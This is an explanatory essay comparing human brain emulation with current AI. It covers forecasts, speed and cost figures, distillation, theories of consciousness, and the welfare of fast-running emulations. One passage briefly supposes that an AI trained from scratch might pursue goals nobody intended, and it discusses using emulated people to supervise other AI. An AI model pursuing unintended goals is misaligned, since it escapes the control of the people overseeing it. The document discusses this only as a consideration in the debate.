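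Forecasts for artificial general intelligence are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before.

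These forecasts change quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. By April, coding had progressed faster than they expected, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because this forecast shifted by more than a year in three months, it is a weak basis for choosing 2027 over 2030.

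The prediction that general AI will arrive before human brain emulation is much more secure than the predicted dates for either. Djbinder, who wrote the 2026 memo on emulation and AI, expects general AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Even the 20-year estimate falls around Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. For emulation to come first, AI progress would have to stall for a couple of decades while brain research stayed on schedule.

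### How fast present AI works

The chipmaker Cerebras keeps a model's weights in memory on wafer-sized chips, so they spend much less time waiting for data. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produces up to 750 tokens a second on this hardware. In Cerebras's own test in July, the model answered the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, or about 16 seconds each.

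Most leading models are slower than that. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* showed the top-scoring models producing roughly 50 to 140 tokens a second in early November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place later that month, produces 103, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. If three tokens make about two words, that is 69 words a second, or 34 times the output of a fast typist.

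Reasoning models write a great deal before they answer, which is one reason it would be wrong to conclude that Fable 5.2 thinks 34 times faster than a person. Fable 5.2 takes about 232 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, long enough to write some 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The amount of reasoning can matter more than its speed. On the November leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran at 50 tokens a second on its lowest effort setting and 67 on its highest, while the wait for an answer rose from under three seconds to nearly six minutes and the model's score rose from 43 to 57.

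More text doesn't reliably mean better thought either. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5, on puzzles of increasing difficulty. The models wrote several times as much on the hardest puzzles and still got far fewer right. Kimi K2 wrote the most and never beat GPT-5. These models are now well behind the best, but the finding about length doesn't depend on how advanced they were. Tokens also differ in when the network settles on them, which *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) examines. Sometimes the early layers fix the choice, and sometimes the later layers keep revising it. The paper treats this later revision as a sign of harder thinking.

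The human side of the comparison is just as uncertain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives only 13 for English conversation, because a listener can predict much of what comes next from context. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister's figure of about 10 counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task. Nobody has measured a language model's reasoning in the same way, and much of it might not change the outcome.

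Time per finished task is a better measure of speed. Fable 5.2 spends an average of 44 minutes generating text for each task in Artificial Analysis's test suite, compared with a median of 13 minutes for similar models. Generating text faster shortens tasks, but not always proportionally. In Cerebras's tests on professional work, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times faster than the ordinary one.

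The work also has to be good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, which published the test. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A faithful emulation of a good employee presumably would, so present AI hasn't made every use of a human mind redundant.

### The price of an hour of thought

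Djbinder's memo estimates what such an employee would cost to run:

20,000 H100s × $2 per hour = $40,000 per clock hour

$40,000 ÷ 5 = $8,000 per hour of thought at five times real time

When an emulation runs at real time, an hour of its thought costs the full $40,000. Djbinder compares this with a senior professional at $200 an hour, who is 40 to 200 times cheaper.

The result depends on the number of chips, their speed and the rental price. The table shows the result as each of these changes in turn, based on the memory and bandwidth limits of an H100.

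| Assumptions | Cost per clock hour | Speed-up factor | Cost per hour of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djbinder's estimate | $40,000 | 1 to 5 | $8,000 to $40,000 |
| Same chips, slowed by memory | $40,000 | 1 to 3 | $13,000 to $40,000 |
| 44,000 chips, with no synapses deleted | $88,000 | 1.2 to 3.6 | $24,000 to $73,000 |
| 20,000 chips bought and used for five years | $15,100 | 1 to 3 | $5,000 to $15,100 |

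The last row includes electricity but not buildings, networking or staff. Even so, the emulation costs at least 25 times as much as the professional. All the rows also leave out the tens of billions of dollars needed to create the emulation.

The comparison with AI is more lopsided, though less so than Djbinder claims. Djbinder estimates that a language model could write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours, making it about a million times as expensive. This estimate counts only the finished text and leaves out the model's reasoning tokens. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that price, a memo that took 24,000 tokens of reasoning and 3,000 of text would cost about $1.08. Three hours of emulation at real time would cost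 $120,000, about 110,000 times as much.

Longer tasks narrow the gap further. Fable 5.2 costs an average of $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. The same money would pay to run djbinder's emulation for 2.4 seconds. At five times real time, that gives 12 seconds of thought, barely enough for a person to read the instructions.

The supply of chips would also limit the number of emulations. Djbinder forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations if every AI chip were used for them. One per cent of the chips would run 20. Djbinder calculates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips.

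A buyer who only wants competent intellectual work has cheaper options, but someone might still pay these prices for a particular person's judgement or for an answer a few hours sooner. Dedicated hardware, such as chips with the wiring built in, could lower these prices.

### Distilling an emulation

Distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system, is another way to cut the cost. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's performance is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, while djbinder's emulation needs 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. If distillation closed that gap and the price fell in proportion, an hour of thought would cost between $8 and $133, less than the $200 professional.

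Nobody knows whether so much compression is possible, and the training data may be a serious obstacle. If the smaller network learned only from what the emulation chose to say and do, at about 10 bits a second, a full year would supply very little:

10 bits per second × 31.5 million seconds = 315 million bits, or about 39 megabytes

Running the emulation for that year in real time would cost $350 million. Its spikes would supply far more data, about 3.2 terabits a second, so engineers would do much better to train on them. They might be able to replace one brain region at a time with a cheaper network that produced the same spikes. Djbinder notes that this depends on the brain dividing cleanly into regions, which is uncertain.

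Djbinder expects distillation to work best for the next few seconds of behaviour. Changes in a person's beliefs and memories over years are much harder to capture, because the emulation would first have to live through those years. A network trained only on outward behaviour would also be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

Even a good distillation would inherit features of the brain's design. Djbinder argues that evolution had to work with slow chemistry, and that much of the brain is devoted to functions abstract work doesn't need, such as controlling muscles. A network designed for the work could leave these out. This seems right for most tasks, so a cheaper emulation would still have to compete with AI that was also getting cheaper.

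### What an emulation could offer that other AI can't

Many supporters of emulation care more about safety than cost. An AI trained from scratch might pursue goals nobody intended, whereas a copy of a decent person should start with that person's values. Supporters have proposed copying trusted people to supervise other AI, gradually improving a copy until it becomes superintelligent, or studying a copy as a working example of human values.

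Schons began researching emulation for reasons like these, but is now less certain of them because AI is advancing quickly. Djbinder's more basic objection is that a copy might not keep the original's values. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives impair memory formation, and losing sleep disrupts learning. If such small chemical changes can alter a person, slightly wrong learning rules could do the same to an emulation, and djbinder thinks the result might be "effectively drunk or insane".

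That objection is strong because the learning rules are the aspect of the brain that researchers understand least. An emulation could seem normal in its first conversation and then drift over the following months. Copying someone trustworthy would also be difficult if the first human emulations combine data from many people, as Schons expects, because they wouldn't be copies of anyone whose character is known.

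Djbinder also argues that researchers can inspect and test language models more easily than emulated people, and that these models already contain a detailed picture of human values from human writing. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a model can describe kindness accurately without being disposed to act kindly, as can a person. Supporters of emulation are right that inheriting a disposition differs from learning a description of one, but they would still have to show that the disposition had survived the copying.

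The scientific case for emulation is much easier to defend. Researchers could repeat an experiment on an emulated brain as often as they liked, change one connection at a time and record every neuron. The Allen Institute hopes this would improve the understanding of Alzheimer's disease, ALS and addiction, and help to test whether new drugs are safe and effective. Schons makes a similar case for mental health research, and also hopes to find computational methods in the brain that engineers could use elsewhere. None of this requires an emulation to be fast or cheaper than a language model. Partial models and emulations of small animals would also help, so the work could be useful long before anyone emulated a human brain.

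Emulations might also matter if governments halted other AI development. Djbinder considers this the best case for investing in them, and estimates how much an early start would help. Suppose a halt has a constant monthly rate of collapse, h, emulations take T months to build, and earlier investment saves Δ months. The investment matters only if the halt would have collapsed during the months it saved:

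chance that the early start matters ≈ h × Δ × e<sup>−hT</sup>

This is largest when h = 1/T. If building takes 12 months and $100 million of early research saves 0.3 months, the best possible result is:

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) = 0.9%

Djbinder thinks 0.3% is more realistic, and gives a 1% chance that the world would both agree on a halt and find emulations useful during it. These numbers are guesses, but numbers this low are why a short head start is worth so little.

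The 12-month figure also depends on general AI already existing and helping with the building. If governments halted AI development before that point, emulation would probably take decades. With h at one-twelfth a month, a halt has a 37% chance of lasting one year, but only about two chances in a billion of lasting 20. A halt that survived its first few years would presumably be more likely to continue than this formula implies. Even so, waiting for emulations would require an agreement that lasted a generation.

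### What advanced AI could speed up

djbinder expects a human emulation to take at least about a year with general AI. Six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment. AI could trace and proofread the neurons, design experiments and write the simulation software, which would remove some of the largest costs in current plans.

AI might help most with finding the learning rules. Researchers could measure these rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and then destroying them to record their molecular state. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation needs. The alternative is to simulate the molecules in a synapse, which currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. But simulation is a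 software problem, so a capable AI might make it far cheaper.

Other steps would still take as long as their chemistry or biology requires. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, preparing the tissue would take weeks, and each trial run on a whole mouse could add two months. Scanning the brain in a month instead of a year would require 12 times as many microscopes, and factories now make only a few hundred of the right kind each year.

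Schons is more doubtful that AI would shorten the whole process so much. Brain emulation has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and many require skills that take years of laboratory work to learn. New findings could also add steps. If accurate models needed hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, even a perfectly planned scan could miss something essential. Djbinder's estimate assumes an AI far more capable than today's, so the two views are compatible, but Schons's concern is a good reason to treat one year as a minimum.

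Testing the finished emulation would also take time. If it ran at three times real time, its operators would have to run it for 20 months to find out whether its personality stayed stable for five subjective years.

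## Whether a fast emulation has experiences, and how long they last

A fast emulation could live through years of misery in a single day. How much that matters depends on whether an emulation is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be one, and on whether running it faster produces more experience per clock hour. Someone could believe that emulations are conscious and still deny that a fast one suffers more per clock hour than a slow one.

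### Functionalism and gradual replacement

Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to distress and attempts to escape. Computational functionalists add that the right computation is enough to produce a mental state, whatever machine runs it.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, stresses in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that functional organisation covers a system's internal causes as well as its behaviour, so the difference between an emulation and a simulation matters. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a table that stores the correct output for every possible history of inputs. The table would behave exactly like the original system but have none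 of its inner workings. An emulation copies those workings, so if computational functionalism is true, an emulation with enough detail is conscious.

Chalmers argued in 1995 for a similar conclusion by imagining that surgeons replace a person's brain cells with silicon parts, one at a time. The argument has four premises:

1. A silicon part could respond to every input exactly as the original neuron would.
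2. If every part did so, the person would behave the same throughout, and would describe their experiences in the same words.
3. If the finished silicon brain had no experiences, they must have either vanished at one replacement or faded gradually.
4. Neither is plausible.

If experience vanished suddenly, its loss would depend on a single cell out of 86 billion. If it faded gradually, the person would at the halfway point see only a faint trace of red while sincerely describing it as vivid. Chalmers also imagined a switch that passes control back and forth between the brain and a silicon duplicate. If the duplicate experienced colours differently, the person's experience would change with every flip, and they would never notice.

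The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living cells, it would fade as the cells disappeared, and people don't always notice when their experience changes. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must accept that a person could reason normally and still be wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing.

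Other critics reject the first premise. Seth cites Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which ties a neuron's signals to its metabolism. These examples show that an exact replacement would be extremely hard to build, but they are less of a problem for an emulation. It could represent nitric oxide as numbers, though tracking chemistry throughout a brain would require far more computation.

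Even if all four premises are true, the argument doesn't quite show that an emulation on graphics chips would be conscious. Its conclusion is about a brain of 86 billion separate silicon parts that send one another physical signals. A graphics chip instead stores millions of neurons as numbers in memory, and the same circuits update them in turn. Some critics accept that the silicon brain could be conscious but deny that an emulation on graphics chips could be.

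### Three reasons to deny it

John Searle, who devised the Chinese Room, argued that simulating a process is not the same as having it, just as a computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get wet. But a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess, so the rainstorm comparison doesn't settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. Seth, who is sceptical of machine consciousness, accepts that a simulation would be conscious if computation is sufficient for consciousness.

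Kanai and Ma make the same point more formally by proving that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal organisation, any system with the same organisation is conscious in the same way. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. They leave open whether an ordinary computer running a brain model would have the same organisation as the brain.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), an emulation would not have the same experience as the brain it copies. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, which measures how far the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applied it to pairs of systems made from simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that simulated the other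 perfectly. According to IIT, the two didn't have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did.

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, under IIT, a computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch therefore believe even a synapse-by-synapse digital simulation of a human brain would experience nothing.

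The calculation by Findlay and colleagues shows what IIT implies, but it doesn't show that IIT is true. Kanai and Ma object that the theory treats pieces of hardware as the units of a computer, when some combination of them might better capture how the system is organised. The theory would also be hard to test on emulations, because a conscious machine and an unconscious one could give identical answers to every question.

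On Seth's own account, the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including those from the heart, gut and other organs. Predicting the body's state helps the brain keep the body alive, and emotions may be how this regulation feels. Even single cells work to stay alive, continually rebuilding their own material. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and its software is separate from its hardware by design. Seth concludes that consciousness probably requires something alive, though not necessarily carbon-based.

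This explains well why human experience is so full of hunger, fear and comfort. It gives less reason to think that a system without metabolism could have no experience. Seth says the arguments against computational functionalism don't disprove it.

The critics disagree about neuromorphic hardware.

| View | Emulation on ordinary chips | Emulation on neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Conscious, with enough detail | Conscious, with enough detail |
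| Searle | Not conscious just because it runs the program | Possibly, if it had the same causal powers as a brain |
| IIT | Not conscious as a brain is | Conscious, if its physical circuits affect one another as neurons do |
| Seth, if consciousness needs continuous signals or precise timing | Probably not | Possibly |
| Seth, if consciousness needs life | No | Only if the hardware were in some sense alive |

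The exemption under IIT depends on a machine's physical circuits, not on whether it is called neuromorphic. Heidelberg's analogue chips, which have a separate circuit for each neuron, are better candidates than SpiNNaker, which simulates neurons in software on many small processors.

### One painful hour at two speeds

If emulations are conscious, their speed could greatly affect how much well-being they have. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds could one day have most of the world's well-being, partly because they could experience so much in each hour. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that this argument depends on measuring an experience's length by how long it feels, not by the clock.

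Suppose an emulation spends one hour of brain time in constant pain. An operator runs that hour at 1,000 times normal speed, and later reruns it at one thousandth of normal speed.

| Speed | Clock time | Amount of pain, by subjective time | Amount of pain, by clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times normal | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |
| Normal | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| One thousandth of normal | 1,000 hours, or 42 days | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |

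If the badness of suffering depends on subjective time, two runs of the same painful experience at different speeds are equally bad. If it depends on clock time, a run that is a million times slower is a million times worse, even though the emulation would describe both in the same words. On the clock-time view, an operator could also make torture almost harmless by running the emulation on faster chips.

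Most people's first reaction probably favours subjective time. Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, illustrates this with a choice between two hours of equally intense pain. Before one of them, something doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will be just like two ordinary hours of pain. It seems common sense to choose the hour at normal speed.

Lee nevertheless argues that a stretch of experience has no felt length of its own. An unexpected sound can seem to last longer than it does without making a light flickering at the same time seem to flicker more slowly. If a single inner clock timed all experience, we would expect the flicker to seem slower too. Felt length also can't simply be the amount of information passing through the mind, because closing your eyes removes a lot of information without making time seem to speed up.

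In Lee's view, experience is a series of brief windows, each of which presents events as lasting a certain time. The whole series has only the length it seems to have in retrospect. But retrospect is a poor measure of suffering, since a drug that erased the memory of an operation wouldn't make the pain harmless. Lee even accepts that five minutes and fifteen minutes of constant pain feel no different in themselves. This undermines the usual reason for counting subjective time, but it doesn't support counting clock time instead.

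Mogensen goes further and asks what "feeling longer" could consist of. One theory is that time seems to slow down, as people report after car accidents, when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. But a pain doesn't seem worse just because other thoughts pass more quickly while it lasts.

Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make an event feel longer. Mogensen can see only one general reason why extra frames would make a steady pain worse. Perhaps consciousness flickers on and off, and faster frames leave less time in the gaps. If each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing all the gaps makes the pain worse by at most:

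(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

If bursts of experience last 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 30, the increase can be at most fourfold. A thousandfold increase would require people to be unconscious for 99.9% of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

Supporters of subjective time reply that, from the inside, nobody could tell the fast run from the slow one. Mogensen answers that the same reasoning would imply that a steady two-second pain is no worse than a steady one-second pain. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be matched with the moment 2t of the longer one, and no pair of moments feels different, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

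This answer is less convincing for two runs of the same emulation at different speeds. A two-second pain at normal speed involves twice as many spikes as a one-second pain, but the fast and slow runs involve exactly the same spikes in the same order. A supporter of subjective time can therefore count events in the brain model. They shouldn't count the computer's updates, because halving the time step would double the updates without doubling the pain.

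Slow runs also create a problem for clock time as a measure of how long an experience lasts. A reader of Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, noted that lowering a processor's clock rate only lengthens the wait between bursts of activity, without slowing the signals inside the processor. Simulating an hour of brain time in steps of 0.1 millisecond takes 36 million updates. A chip that did each update in 100 nanoseconds would be active for 3.6 seconds in total, whether it finished in 3.6 seconds or spread the work over 42 days.

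If the idle gaps don't count, the slow run on this chip is no worse than the fast one, but a slower chip that was busy for all 42 days would still produce 1,000 hours of pain. It is hard to see why it should matter to the emulation whether the chip idles between updates or is always busy. Mogensen does allow that consciousness might hold its content from one update to the next, as a screen holds an image, in which case the idle gaps would count too.

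Subjective time gives the more believable verdict on this case, but nobody has explained what makes it the right measure, so it would be unwise to rely on it completely. Mogensen puts the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10 to 30%, compared with the 70% that the researcher Jason Schukraft had given. Suppose someone gives subjective time a 20% chance of being the right measure for emulations, and clock time 80%:

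fast run: 0.2 × 3,600 seconds + 0.8 × 3.6 seconds = 723 seconds, or about 12 minutes

slow run: 0.2 × 1 hour + 0.8 × 1,000 hours = about 800 hours

Even someone who mostly trusts the clock should therefore treat the 3.6-second run as a serious harm.

### Test runs, failures, pauses and resets

Builders would have to make decisions about these risks long before philosophers agreed about them. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. As BioEdge reports, this means assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as wrong as pinching a real one's, unless there was good evidence that the emulation couldn't feel it. Emulations wouldn't immediately spare laboratory animals, because making them accurate will probably require experiments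 on real animals, as Gizmodo noted in its report of a talk by Sandberg.

The first emulations of any species will probably be faulty. An article carried by MacSurfer suggests that a model showing something like an epileptic seizure would probably not be conscious, but would be close enough to working to cause concern. A model that worked slightly better could be worse off if its pain circuits worked but its speech didn't, because it could suffer without being able to tell anyone.

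Speed makes such a fault more dangerous. If an operator left a faulty emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed over a 60-hour weekend, it would go through nearly seven years of brain time. Even an alarm that stopped the run after ten seconds would allow almost three hours of subjective distress. Running the test very slowly would give the operator more time to react, but it would prolong the distress if clock time determines how long an experience lasts. The safest test is short in both clock time and brain time, so it runs close to normal speed and stops automatically after a set amount of brain time.

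Sandberg also suggests virtual painkillers, which could work better than real ones because programmers could bypass the pain circuits. Using them seems worthwhile unless the test is about pain. They wouldn't prevent fear or confusion, though, and a human emulation that woke without a body might feel a lot of both.

Pausing an emulation is probably harmless in itself. Nothing in the model changes during the pause, so the emulation resumes mid-thought. If suffering is measured in subjective time, even a century-long pause adds none. If it is measured in clock time, the pause adds suffering only if experience continues while the machine computes nothing. Any harm would come from what the emulation missed, such as the rest of its friends' lives.

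Restoring an emulation to a state saved before a painful test removes its memory of the pain, but the pain still happened, just as it did for a patient who felt pain during an operation and later forgot it. A researcher who repeats the test 1,000 times from the same saved state might cause 1,000 painful episodes, even if the emulation remembers none of them.

A reset also erases any changes in the emulation since the save. *Can software suffer?*, the publisher's announcement of Sandberg's paper on Cision, asks what it means to "kill" one version while others keep running. Deleting a version that separated from the others a minute ago looks like a minute of amnesia. A version that separated five subjective years ago has memories and perhaps friendships that no other copy shares, so deleting it looks much more like a death. At 1,000 times normal speed, those five years would take less than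 two days.
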